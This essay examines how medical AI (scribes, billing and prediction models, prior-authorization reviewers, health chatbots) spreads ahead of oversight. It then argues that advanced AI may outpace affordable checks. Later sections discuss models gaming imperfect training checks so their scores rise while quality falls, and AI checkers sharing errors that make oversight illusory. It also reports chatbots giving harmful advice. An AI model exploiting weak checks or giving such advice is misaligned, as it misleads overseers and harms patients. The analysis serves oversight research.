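| What the radiologist does with unflagged X-rays | Tool finds 90% | Tool finds 80% after drift |
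|---|---|---|
| Reads them as carefully as ever | 10 | 20 |
| Catches half of the tool's misses | 50 | 100 |
| Accepts them as normal | 100 | 200 |

The first row is optimistic because it assumes the radiologist and the tool struggle with different X-rays, when in fact both find faint breaks hard. Without the tool, the radiologist would miss 100 fractures. A careful reader therefore benefits greatly from the tool and loses little when it drifts. A reader who accepts every unflagged X-ray gains nothing in accuracy even when the tool works well, and after the drift misses twice as many fractures as before the hospital bought it. The reports would show no problem, because that reader never records the fractures the tool overlooks.

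## Medical AI that spreads without clearance

The company behind the wrist tool needed the FDA's permission before it could sell to hospitals. Much of the medical AI that doctors and patients use every day has never gone through that process. According to AMA survey data, 72% of American physicians used AI in their practice in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years* breaks the figure down by use, with 28% using AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% using it to help with a diagnosis.

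The gap is wider in a direct count of uses. The insurance claims that Zhang and colleagues searched held only about 14,000 billed uses of AI over six years. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial of software that writes visit notes, about 160 physicians used the software in more than 15,000 visits in two months. Insurers pay no separate fee for the use of such software, so a search of claims would not find any of those uses.

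### Software that writes visit notes

Suppose a mother takes her son to a clinic for his sore wrist. The doctor switches on an AI scribe, which records the conversation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the visit note. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. Some products also suggest billing codes. Newer tools may assign codes without a human coder, according to *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

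Hospitals bought these tools quickly. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784 American hospitals using Epic's patient records had adopted a scribe by June 2025. This figure overstates daily use because the study counted any hospital whose parent health system had introduced a scribe or was introducing one. At Vanderbilt University, more than 2,400 clinicians got access on the same day in January 2025, and by the end of March scribes had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes (Vanderbilt University, 2026).

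The time savings are modest. In the randomized trial, physicians using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than physicians without a scribe, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Physicians reported less exhaustion with either product, and said that clinically significant mistakes occurred "occasionally". A second randomized trial, summarized in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, found a saving of about 22 minutes a day with no loss of note quality.

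The doctor who signs an AI-written visit note is usually the only person who checks it. GAO found few independent studies of the notes' accuracy. Some products don't keep the recording, so nobody can later compare the note with what the patient said. Even with recordings, checking is slow because listening to 100 visits of 20 minutes each takes more than 33 hours, while a radiologist can re-read 100 wrist X-rays in less than two.

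### What scribes do to the bill

Doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, and more complex visits pay more. If the boy's mother also mentions his asthma and the doctor adjusts his inhaler, the visit may qualify for a higher level. A tired doctor might leave the asthma out of the note, but a scribe will probably include it. The clinic then earns more for the same care, and the bill is more accurate. If the mother mentioned the asthma only in passing and the software recorded it as a problem the doctor had managed, the clinic would be upcoding, or billing for more than the visit justified. The insurer could see the same note in either case.

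Estimates of the extra revenue vary widely.

| Where | Extra revenue per clinician per month |
|---|---|
| One multihospital system, in a vendor's case study | $1,004 |
| University of California San Francisco (UCSF) | about $254 |
| Five academic health systems | $167 |

The vendor's figure appears in PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute held with hospitals, insurers and developers. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared UCSF physicians before and after they adopted a scribe with colleagues who didn't. The adopters saw 0.8 more patients a week and billed slightly more for each visit, and insurers did not refuse more of their claims. Mass General Brigham, one of the five systems in the last row, describes the figure there as revenue from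 seeing more patients, so it may leave out any gain from higher billing levels. Doctors in both studies chose whether to use a scribe, and the ones who did may have been getting busier anyway.

Insurers think the effect is much larger. Blue Cross Blue Shield's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* estimates that AI coding tools may account for $663 million in hospital inpatient spending, and that more aggressive coding may account for at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending. A later Blue Cross study put the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025, according to *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that an audit of the hospital system where one diagnosis code had risen fastest found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. The audit looked at the most suspicious system, so it can't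 show how common the problem is.

Insurers have an interest in these numbers, and hospitals have an interest in disputing them. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) replies that insurers upcode too, citing a MedPAC finding that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. Makers of the billing tools blame the billing system, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

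Holmgren and colleagues say their data can't distinguish upcoding from extra care or more accurate coding. Some insurers have stopped trying to tell the difference and use algorithms to lower payment for visits that look too complex. PHTI warns that this could hurt small and rural practices that never bought a scribe, because they would lose income without having gained any from using one.

### Prediction models in hospital records

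Hospital record software often comes with models that use data already in the record, such as age, test results and past admissions, to score a patient's risk of getting worse, returning after discharge or missing an appointment. Hospitals rarely get a separate fee for using these models. The federal office for health technology reports that 71% of hospitals used them in 2024 (ASTP, 2025). Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* puts use at 90% among hospitals with the leading supplier's record system and 50% among the rest. The share of hospitals using the models for billing rose by 25 percentage points in one year.

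Hospitals need to test these models on their own patients, as became clear with the Epic sepsis model after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. In 2023, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, according to survey data described in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. In the federal survey for 2024, reported by Healthcare Dive, 82% had evaluated accuracy, 74% had evaluated bias, and 79% had done some evaluation or monitoring after installation.

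Those figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because the surveys asked different questions. ASTP also notes that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. A hospital that tested only two of its 20 models could therefore count among the 82%.

Hospitals were less likely to test billing models locally than models of inpatient risk. The paper reporting the 2023 figures suggests that hospitals may wrongly think of administrative software as safer. For example, if a clinic uses a model to predict missed appointments and double-books the patients it expects not to come, those who do come wait longest, and many of them may lack a car or a flexible job.

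### Software that reviews requests for care

Insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before a treatment. The insurer's software can compare the request with its rules and approve it, ask for more information or recommend refusal. Doctors now use AI to write the requests too. Participants in the PHTI workshop described "bot wars", in which the two sides' software sends more and more messages back and forth. Each round costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30, and PHTI found no evidence that AI had lowered the total cost.

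Traditional Medicare had rarely required approval in advance. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with six technology companies reviewing requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates a company's payment by taking the average Medicare spending on the service in that region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. If the average is $800 and the company's share comes to 15% after these steps, the company earns $120 for each refusal that stands. It earns nothing for an approval, though it still has to pay for the review.

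CMS built in several protections. A clinician must review every refusal, doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company gets one payment per patient for a given service however many times it refuses. The company loses that payment if the refusal is overturned. CMS also audits decisions.

An appeal can correct a refusal only if someone files it. PHTI reports that doctors and patients in private Medicare plans appealed 12% of refusals and won 82% of those appeals. At the same rates, 1,000 WISeR refusals would lead to about 98 reversals, and the company would keep its payment for the other 902 whether or not those refusals were right. Unlimited resubmission should raise the number of corrections. But the reviewing clinician sees the software's recommendation first, and EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the program's records, doubts that the clinician's review is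 an independent check.

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports on a study, led by Hannah Neprash, that compared the pilot states with other states over the first six months. Patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other services, with the largest gap in the first three months. Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Medicare can measure its savings right away, but learning whether those patients needed the treatment will take much longer.

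Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* also describes many ordinary failures, found in letters from CMS to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company had agreed to decide within three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. In Washington, CMS questioned the company's pattern of refusals, and hospitals reported waits of four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that patients had previously received in about two. The letters don't show that any patient lost necessary care, and the companies that replied blamed a rushed start.

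CMS is better placed to supervise this AI than a hospital is to supervise its AI scribe, because CMS has contracts with the companies, receives data on their decisions and can withhold their pay, as it threatened to do in Ohio. Congress may end the pilot anyway. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee has approved a ban on funding the pilot, and the current spending law expires on December 11.

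### Chatbots that give health advice

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. They don't need a prescription or an insurer's approval, and many pay nothing. The FDA's authority depends largely on what a company says its product is for. A program sold to diagnose skin cancer is a medical device, while a general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about a mole generally isn't, even if the user treats the answer as a diagnosis.

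Testing a chatbot without human users can be misleading. Researchers at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where they should seek help. Some used a chatbot, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home. Working alone from the same descriptions, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using those chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the comparison group. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a test without human users wouldn't show whether they do.

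### Mental health

Golshani and Joseph found no devices under a psychiatric panel on the FDA's list, yet many people already use AI for mental health advice. In a 2025 survey by RAND, a policy institute, about 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. That is roughly 5.4 million people, and more than nine in ten of them said the advice helped. Chatbots are available at any hour, while therapists are expensive and often have waiting lists.

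Psychiatry has no scan or biopsy that settles most diagnoses. A clinician interviews the patient and compares the answers with written criteria. Before the American Psychiatric Association published its current manual in 2013, it ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient within about two weeks. The association measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalized anxiety.

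To see what 0.28 means, suppose each clinician diagnoses depression in 30 of 100 patients. By chance alone they would agree on 58 patients, because 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is the share of the remaining 42 on which they also agree:

agreement = 0.58 + 0.28 × 0.42 ≈ 0.70

The two clinicians agree on about 70 patients, but in most of those cases neither diagnoses depression. Of the 30 patients whom the first clinician diagnoses, the second confirms only about 15. If a model were trained on one clinician's diagnoses, a colleague would reject about half of them. Structured interviews produce better agreement, but they take longer, and clinicians don't routinely use them.

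Treatment is easier to measure than diagnosis. A common depression questionnaire has nine questions and gives a score from 0 to 27, so researchers can track symptoms every week. But relapse may take months or years to appear, and suicide is so rare that a trial of a few hundred people can't show whether a chatbot prevents or causes it.

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot for treatment, which researchers at Dartmouth College reported in 2025, used this kind of score. It tested Therabot, which they had trained on conversations written in the style of evidence-based therapy. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference is large for a month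 of treatment, but people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better. The trial also didn't compare Therabot with a therapist.

The Dartmouth team also monitored the conversations. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from the chatbot. Few people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot have anyone monitoring their conversations. The result is good evidence that a carefully built and supervised chatbot can help, but weak evidence about the products most people use.

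Some harms are well documented. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave dieting tips to people seeking help with eating disorders. Other cases are harder to judge, because a record of the conversations can't show what the person would have done without them. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility.

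At this scale, even rare problems affect many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would find about 1.1 million people at risk but also raise 8 million false alarms, so nearly nine flags in ten would be wrong. It also isn't always clear what a good reply would be. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge the model's answers in difficult conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

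The FDA has moved slowly on generative AI for mental health. Its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss the technology, using the example of a prescription chatbot for depression. By June 2026 the agency had authorized no generative AI device, and in its August discussion paper it asks questions but sets no rules. An app marketed to reduce stress can count as a wellness product, while one marketed to treat depression is a device. Woebot Health spent years developing a therapy chatbot and seeking FDA authorization, but closed its app in June 2025. Its founder cited the cost and difficulty of meeting the agency's requirements. General-purpose chatbots, whose makers did not claim to treat depression, stayed available.

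States have acted sooner. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The Illinois law can stop a company from advertising an AI therapist but has much less effect on a teenager who types their worries into a general chatbot.

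### Why these tools spread

In each of these cases, somebody benefited quickly from the AI, while its mistakes were hard to see or harmed somebody else. A hospital gets shorter notes and bills more within months, Medicare spends less within weeks, and a lonely person gets an answer within seconds. None of them first had to confirm that the note was complete, the refusal correct or the advice sound.

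These examples don't show that AI spreads faster where nobody can check it, because they were chosen for having spread, and unchecked products that nobody bought left no record. They are also consistent with the data explanation. Language models learned from enormous amounts of text, much of it public, and hospitals had already moved their records onto computers, so developers didn't have to digitize material first, as they would with glass slides. But wide use of these products, like that of the original sepsis model, didn't depend on checkable answers. Such answers seem to matter more for FDA clearance, because a company must be able to produce the evidence the agency requires.

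Outside radiology, AI scribes spread without a billing code because they raise the value of visits that insurers already pay for, as noise-removing software does for scans. Changaris and Niameh (2026) argue in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* that AI remains hard to adopt because most tools have no way to earn reimbursement. That is true of risk alerts that a clinician must review for no extra pay.

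### The case for leaving low-risk AI alone

Many developers and doctors would say regulation should work this way. A scribe only drafts a note, which a doctor reads before signing, and doctors made many mistakes in notes they typed themselves. The randomized trial of two scribes recorded one adverse event, which was mild. Companies update this software constantly, and FDA review could delay a new version for months. Without a chatbot, a person who can't find or afford a therapist may get no help at all.

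This argument is persuasive for scribes that only write notes. It is much weaker for software that helps refuse treatment or a chatbot talking to someone in danger, where one error can do serious harm and no professional may be involved in the conversation. Risk also depends on how the output is used. Hospitals use notes and billing codes to train prediction models, as Epic did for its first sepsis model, so a condition that a scribe wrongly adds to a patient's notes can become a false label in the training data.

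Review before sale would also miss much of what has gone wrong. The FDA could test how accurately an AI scribe records a conversation, but not whether a hospital will use it to bill more. The agency also has no say over how Medicare pays its reviewers. Those problems appear only after deployment, and finding them requires people to compare a sample of notes with the recordings, or to review a random sample of refusals without seeing the software's recommendation. That work costs money, and the organizations best placed to do it are often the ones that profit from the tool.

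## From medical devices to advanced AI: the argument and its premises

Most FDA-authorized AI is in radiology, largely because scans were already digital, there was a cheap and fairly good way to check the AI's results, and hospitals already earned money from every scan. AI scribes and chatbots spread without FDA authorization because someone benefited from them quickly. Similar forces may decide where advanced AI goes first. Advanced AI here means general-purpose models and the agents built on them, which are programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

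The argument that people will deploy some of this AI before they can oversee it has four premises:

1. AI comes first to work where data and quick checks make it cheap to build.
2. It spreads where the people who choose it get paid for using it or save money.
3. Oversight needs affordable checks on real outcomes, and somebody with the authority to act on them.
4. The checks that developers use in training can be cheap while checks on real outcomes stay expensive.

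If all four premises are true, deployment will outpace oversight in work where payment and training signals are strong but outcomes are slow, costly or disputed. A training signal is feedback on how well a model did, such as a label or a passed test.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that no one will withhold an AI from use until people can check its results. The FDA does this for some medical software, in a limited way. Elsewhere, the company that stands to gain from the AI usually decides whether to use it.

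### What a check costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model that decision. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do. In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and usable knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on people:

cost to verify = w × t / S

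Here w is an expert's wage, t is the feedback delay and S is the expert's experience. Experience lowers the cost of a check because experienced experts can often tell that an answer is wrong before the outcome shows it. The company will pay at most B, its verification budget, for a check. It automates a task if the AI costs less than a person, and checks the result if the check costs less than B.

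Suppose each task takes a person one hour, w is $100, S is 2 and B is $50. If it takes 0.1 hours, or six minutes, to find out whether an answer is right, the check costs 100 × 0.1 / 2 = $5 and the company pays for it. If it takes four hours, the check costs $200 and the company skips it.

Tasks fall into four zones according to the two costs. The table shows one invented task in each zone, before and after a doubling of computing power halves the cost to automate.

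| Cost to automate | Feedback delay | Cost to verify | Zone before | Zone after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.1 hours | $5 | Safe Industrial: AI does it, people check | The same |
| $20 | 4 hours | $200 | Runaway Risk: AI does it, nobody checks | The same |
| $150 | 0.1 hours | $5 | Human Artisan: people do it and could check AI | Safe Industrial |
| $150 | 4 hours | $200 | Pure Tacit: people do it and couldn't afford to check AI | Runaway Risk |

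The last task enters the Runaway Risk Zone because its cost to automate falls from $150 to $75, below the $100 wage, while checking it still costs $200. More computing power makes AI cheaper to use but doesn't make its work cheaper for people to check.

Catalini and colleagues summarize the problem with the measurability gap, which is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can afford to check. Before the doubling, the gap in the table is 2/4 − 2/4 = 0, although AI is already doing one task unchecked. Afterwards, the gap is 4/4 − 2/4 = 0.5, and two tasks go unchecked. A gap of zero therefore doesn't guarantee safety. They acknowledge this and note that the danger comes from the tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone.

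### Experience can shrink

The cost of checking can also rise. An expert with twice the experience would cut the price of the four-hour check from $200 to $100 at the same wage, but raise it to $300 at three times the wage. Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to become scarcer, because trainees acquire it by doing the routine work that AI takes over. If S fell from 2 to 1, a check with a delay of 0.8 hours would cost $80 instead of $40 and exceed the $50 budget.

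Catalini and colleagues cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits their account, but it doesn't show that the next generation of experts will be worse at checking. Radiology training positions in the United States grew by a third between 2010 and 2022, while AI was spreading through the specialty. Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated practice as a substitute for routine work.

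Checking AI can also speed up automation. When a radiologist corrects an AI-drafted report, the correction can become training data for the next version of the software.

### Two things the formula misses

The formula counts waiting time as working time. It puts the cost of a second wrist X-ray after two weeks (336 hours) at 100 × 336 / 2 = $16,800, when the real cost is that of another X-ray and a minute of a radiologist's time. Catalini and colleagues defend this by treating the delay as a period in which someone is responsible for an undetected error. They have a point when an AI works at high volume, because a hospital that runs the wrist tool on 10,000 X-rays a year would run it on about 385 more before the first patient came back. But the expense then comes from continuing to use the tool, and the hospital could reduce it by using the tool on fewer X-rays at first.

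The formula also assumes that every answer is checked. Suppose a company uses an AI 10,000 times a year and checks 500 of the answers at $200 each. The checks cost $100,000, or $10 per answer the AI gives, which is well within B. If one answer in 100 is wrong, the sample will contain about five errors, enough to estimate roughly how often the AI fails, but about 95 other errors will get through. A company can use sampling to decide whether to keep using an AI, but sampling can't protect the people affected by the errors it misses.

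### Data matter less and quick checks matter more

General-purpose models have weakened the part of the argument about data. The wrist company needed 50,000 labelled X-rays for one task. A large language model learns from text on almost every subject, and a user can then give it a new task by describing it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes progress in computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do something new.

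This still leaves some fields at a disadvantage. Organizations rely on a great deal of unwritten knowledge, which a model can't learn from documents, just as pathology software can't learn from unscanned slides.

Being able to check results quickly seems to have become more important. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents had written. Wei's rule about verification and Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks both predict this pattern.

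Safety can slow learning too. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving, because they had to do it on roads where mistakes hurt people.

All this explains how good AI becomes at a task better than it explains where people use it. Hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model although its answers were hard to check, and millions of people ask chatbots for mental health advice. Catalini and colleagues warn that some slow, hard-to-judge work is dangerously easy to fake, because an AI can produce persuasive arguments or good quarterly figures long before anyone knows whether the decision was right. Quick checks make AI likely to do a task well, but people may also use it for tasks it only appears to do well.

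### Savings on the work, pressure on the review

Payment is simpler outside medicine. A hospital may buy a tool whose benefits go to an insurer, but most companies that buy AI also pay the wages it might save. In the example above, a company that replaces a $100 hour of work with $75 of AI keeps the $25 difference without needing a billing code.

The saving may shrink if people have to review what the AI produces. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a study in which coding agents increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues usually review) by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers concluded that the main constraint was moving from writing code to reviewing, integrating and distributing it. Some of the extra lines may also have been unnecessary, so not all of them can be counted as work waiting to be released.

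Once review is the bottleneck, a company can gain by doing less of it. An MIT Sloan article on the Catalini paper reports that AI systems now produce more code than any one person can realistically audit, and that the code often ships anyway. If companies earn more from AI's output than from checking it, the same financial incentive can speed up deployment and weaken oversight.

### Who pays for the mistakes

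Whether a company checks its AI's answers depends on how much of the harm from wrong answers it would have to pay for. Suppose the AI costs $75 per task and a person costs $100. One AI answer in 100 causes $10,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $100 per task. For simplicity, assume that the person never makes this mistake and that a check always catches it. The table gives the company's cost per task.

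| | Person | AI, unchecked | AI with a $5 check | AI with a $200 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays for all the harm | $100 | $175 | $80 | $275 |
| Company pays for a tenth of the harm | $100 | $85 | $80 | $275 |

When a check costs $5, the company checks the AI whether it pays for all the harm or a tenth of it. When the check costs $200, the company keeps the person if it pays for all the harm and uses the AI unchecked if it pays for a tenth. Making the company liable doesn't lead it to buy the expensive check, but it keeps the AI out of the job. If the person made the same mistakes as often as the AI and only the $200 check were available, the unchecked AI would be the cheapest choice in both rows and would cause no more harm than the person.

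Catalini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which liability, compulsory insurance and audit requirements raise the budget B that a company chooses. When liability is close to zero, so is the budget. They add that buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work will tend to buy whatever is cheaper, which drives careful sellers out of the market.

Law offers some evidence that penalties work. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers now check AI-written briefs before filing them because courts have punished lawyers who cited cases that an AI had invented. Looking up a case takes minutes, as in the example of the $5 check. Penalties might do less to make lawyers catch an AI's poor advice on strategy, because nobody can look up whether that advice is good.

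The same paper classes clinical medicine as a field where checking remains intact, because doctors still review what AI writes. That may be too generous, since clinicians in the Kenyan study also reviewed a language model's advice and let most of its harmful recommendations through.

A payer can also insist on checks. CMS withholds or reduces payment to the companies in its prior-authorization pilot, and Japan ties some radiology payments to safe management of AI. The payer must be large enough to set terms and able to see how the AI performs. A firm that uses an AI agent on its own accounts may have no outside payer like this.

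### Authority to stop a system

In most fields, including software and marketing, a company usually needs no approval before it uses AI. Aviation and medicine are exceptions. According to Lawfare, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new airplane before it flies, and separate rules cover who may fly it and how airlines maintain it.

Approval doesn't guarantee oversight, though. The FDA clears most AI devices without evidence that patients benefit, and it has learned little about how they perform afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose extending prior restrictions to AI in general. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they set out the drawbacks of limiting what companies may release and propose investing in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They acknowledge that governments have been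 reluctant to make that investment. Until governments do, resilience is a weak answer to systems companies already use.

People with the authority to act also need a record of what the AI did. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) defines a "verifiability gap" as the checking that a delegated task requires minus the checking an institution can still do. A bank can have this gap even if its AI's decisions are good. If its agent made 1,000 sound payments but kept no record of its reasons, the bank couldn't show that the payments were sound or trace the first bad one. Clinics have much the same gap when their AI scribes delete the recording.

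This makes the premise about oversight the most secure of the four, though partly because it is close to a definition. If nobody can afford to find out what happened, or nobody can act on it, there is no oversight. It is uncertain how many uses of advanced AI will be in that position.

### Cheap checks in training

The gap between training and use is easiest to see with an AI that writes software. In training, a computer can score each attempt within seconds by running tests. Those tests won't show whether the program is secure or whether another engineer will be able to change it next year.

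*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets stricter requirements for a good check. The check must track the truth, take far less effort than producing an answer, and keep working when a model is trained hard to pass it. The paper finds such checks only in formal domains, such as mathematical proofs, running programs and games with fixed rules. Human ratings, models trained to imitate those ratings, and AI judges all fail the last requirement under enough training.

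A simulation in the paper shows how an imperfect check limits improvement. It generated 4,096 candidate answers and kept the one the check scored highest. When the check's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the chosen answer delivered only half the improvement that a perfect check would have found. In real training, relying on an imperfect check can eventually reduce quality. The paper cites work by Gao and colleagues in which a model trained against a fixed imitation of human ratings kept raising its score, while the true quality of its answers rose and then fell.

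An AI could therefore look better and better to its developer while getting worse at the job. This is a larger version of the problem with chest X-ray labels, where a model could score well by learning to recognize the chest drain.

Checking finished work is expensive even when an AI does it. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured the cost of writing and fact-checking misleading articles. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, and an AI agent then spent more than 20 cents checking it. Web searches made up about two thirds of the checking cost on average.

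But even when checking an answer costs more than 100 times as much as producing it, a company may still check. In Catalini and colleagues' model, it does so whenever the price of checking is below B, however little the answer cost to produce, and twenty cents is very little to pay for checking a medical report or a contract. The ratio matters more when the person who pays for the check isn't the one who gains from the output, as with misleading articles. It also matters when the volume is huge, since checking 1,000 articles would cost about $200 and checking a million would cost about $200,000.

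So the premise holds for much valuable work, but not for work such as formal proofs, where a computer can easily check both the practice attempts in training and the finished product in use.

### AI as the checker

If people are too expensive, another AI might do the checking. In Catalini and colleagues' extended model, the cost to verify is the lower of the human and AI prices, and the AI price falls as computing power grows. An AI that checked the four-hour task for $20 would bring it within the $50 budget, and the company would then record the task as verified. Catalini and colleagues call this verification an illusion if the two AIs make the same mistakes.

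Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both models accept 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, or five false claims in 1,000. If ρ is 0.25, they both accept about 21 in 1,000. In the worst case, the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, so both accept 50 in 1,000.

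Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with openly available weights on five sets of true and false claims. They found correlations of about 0.25 between the models' answers, after adjusting for some models' tendency to say yes. In the worst cases, 37% of the claims that two models both judged true were false. The models judged the same fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may overlap more when one model checks another's writing.

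Choosing a checker from another company did little to reduce shared errors. When the team read the models' judgments from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the team read the models another way. This is because, in the formula, shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, so a more accurate checker may help more than one that is less similar.

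However, models may share more of their mistakes as they become more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, were more likely to give the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

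*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even closer match in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones could behave differently.

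Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But the test misses a model that consistently accepts only the false claim. The team also trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two models accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

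AI checking is more useful when the checker has something to compare the answer with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no separate statement of what a program should do can only check the code against itself. Similarly, a second AI checking an AI scribe's visit note can tell from the note alone whether it sounds plausible, but it needs the recording to find the asthma that the boy's mother mentioned only in passing.

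This limits how far AI can lower the cost to verify. AI can replace hours of listening, searching and comparing, which would bring a lot of work within an ordinary budget. But it can't shorten the wait to see whether a patient has a heart attack, or settle what counts as sepsis.

### If adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will spread quickly enough to escape control. In a 2025 essay, they compare AI to electricity. Factory productivity didn't rise until nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around electricity. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades too, since organizations and laws change slowly, and they expect adoption to stay slowest where mistakes have serious consequences.

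Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for safety-critical work is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used modern AI. They attribute much of this lag to safety, because complex models are harder to test, and they name the FDA as one of the bodies that enforce this limit on adoption. They also mention the curbs on automated trading that followed the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

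The Epic sepsis model, their example of a complex model that failed, fits poorly. It was only a weighted sum, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders showed that it performed badly. The trading curbs also came after the crash. Regulators can respond to a failure that everybody sees, but the argument here is about failures that few people notice.

Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is right that headlines exaggerate adoption. It cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but trying AI is still different from relying on it, including at hospitals that count as having adopted an AI scribe.

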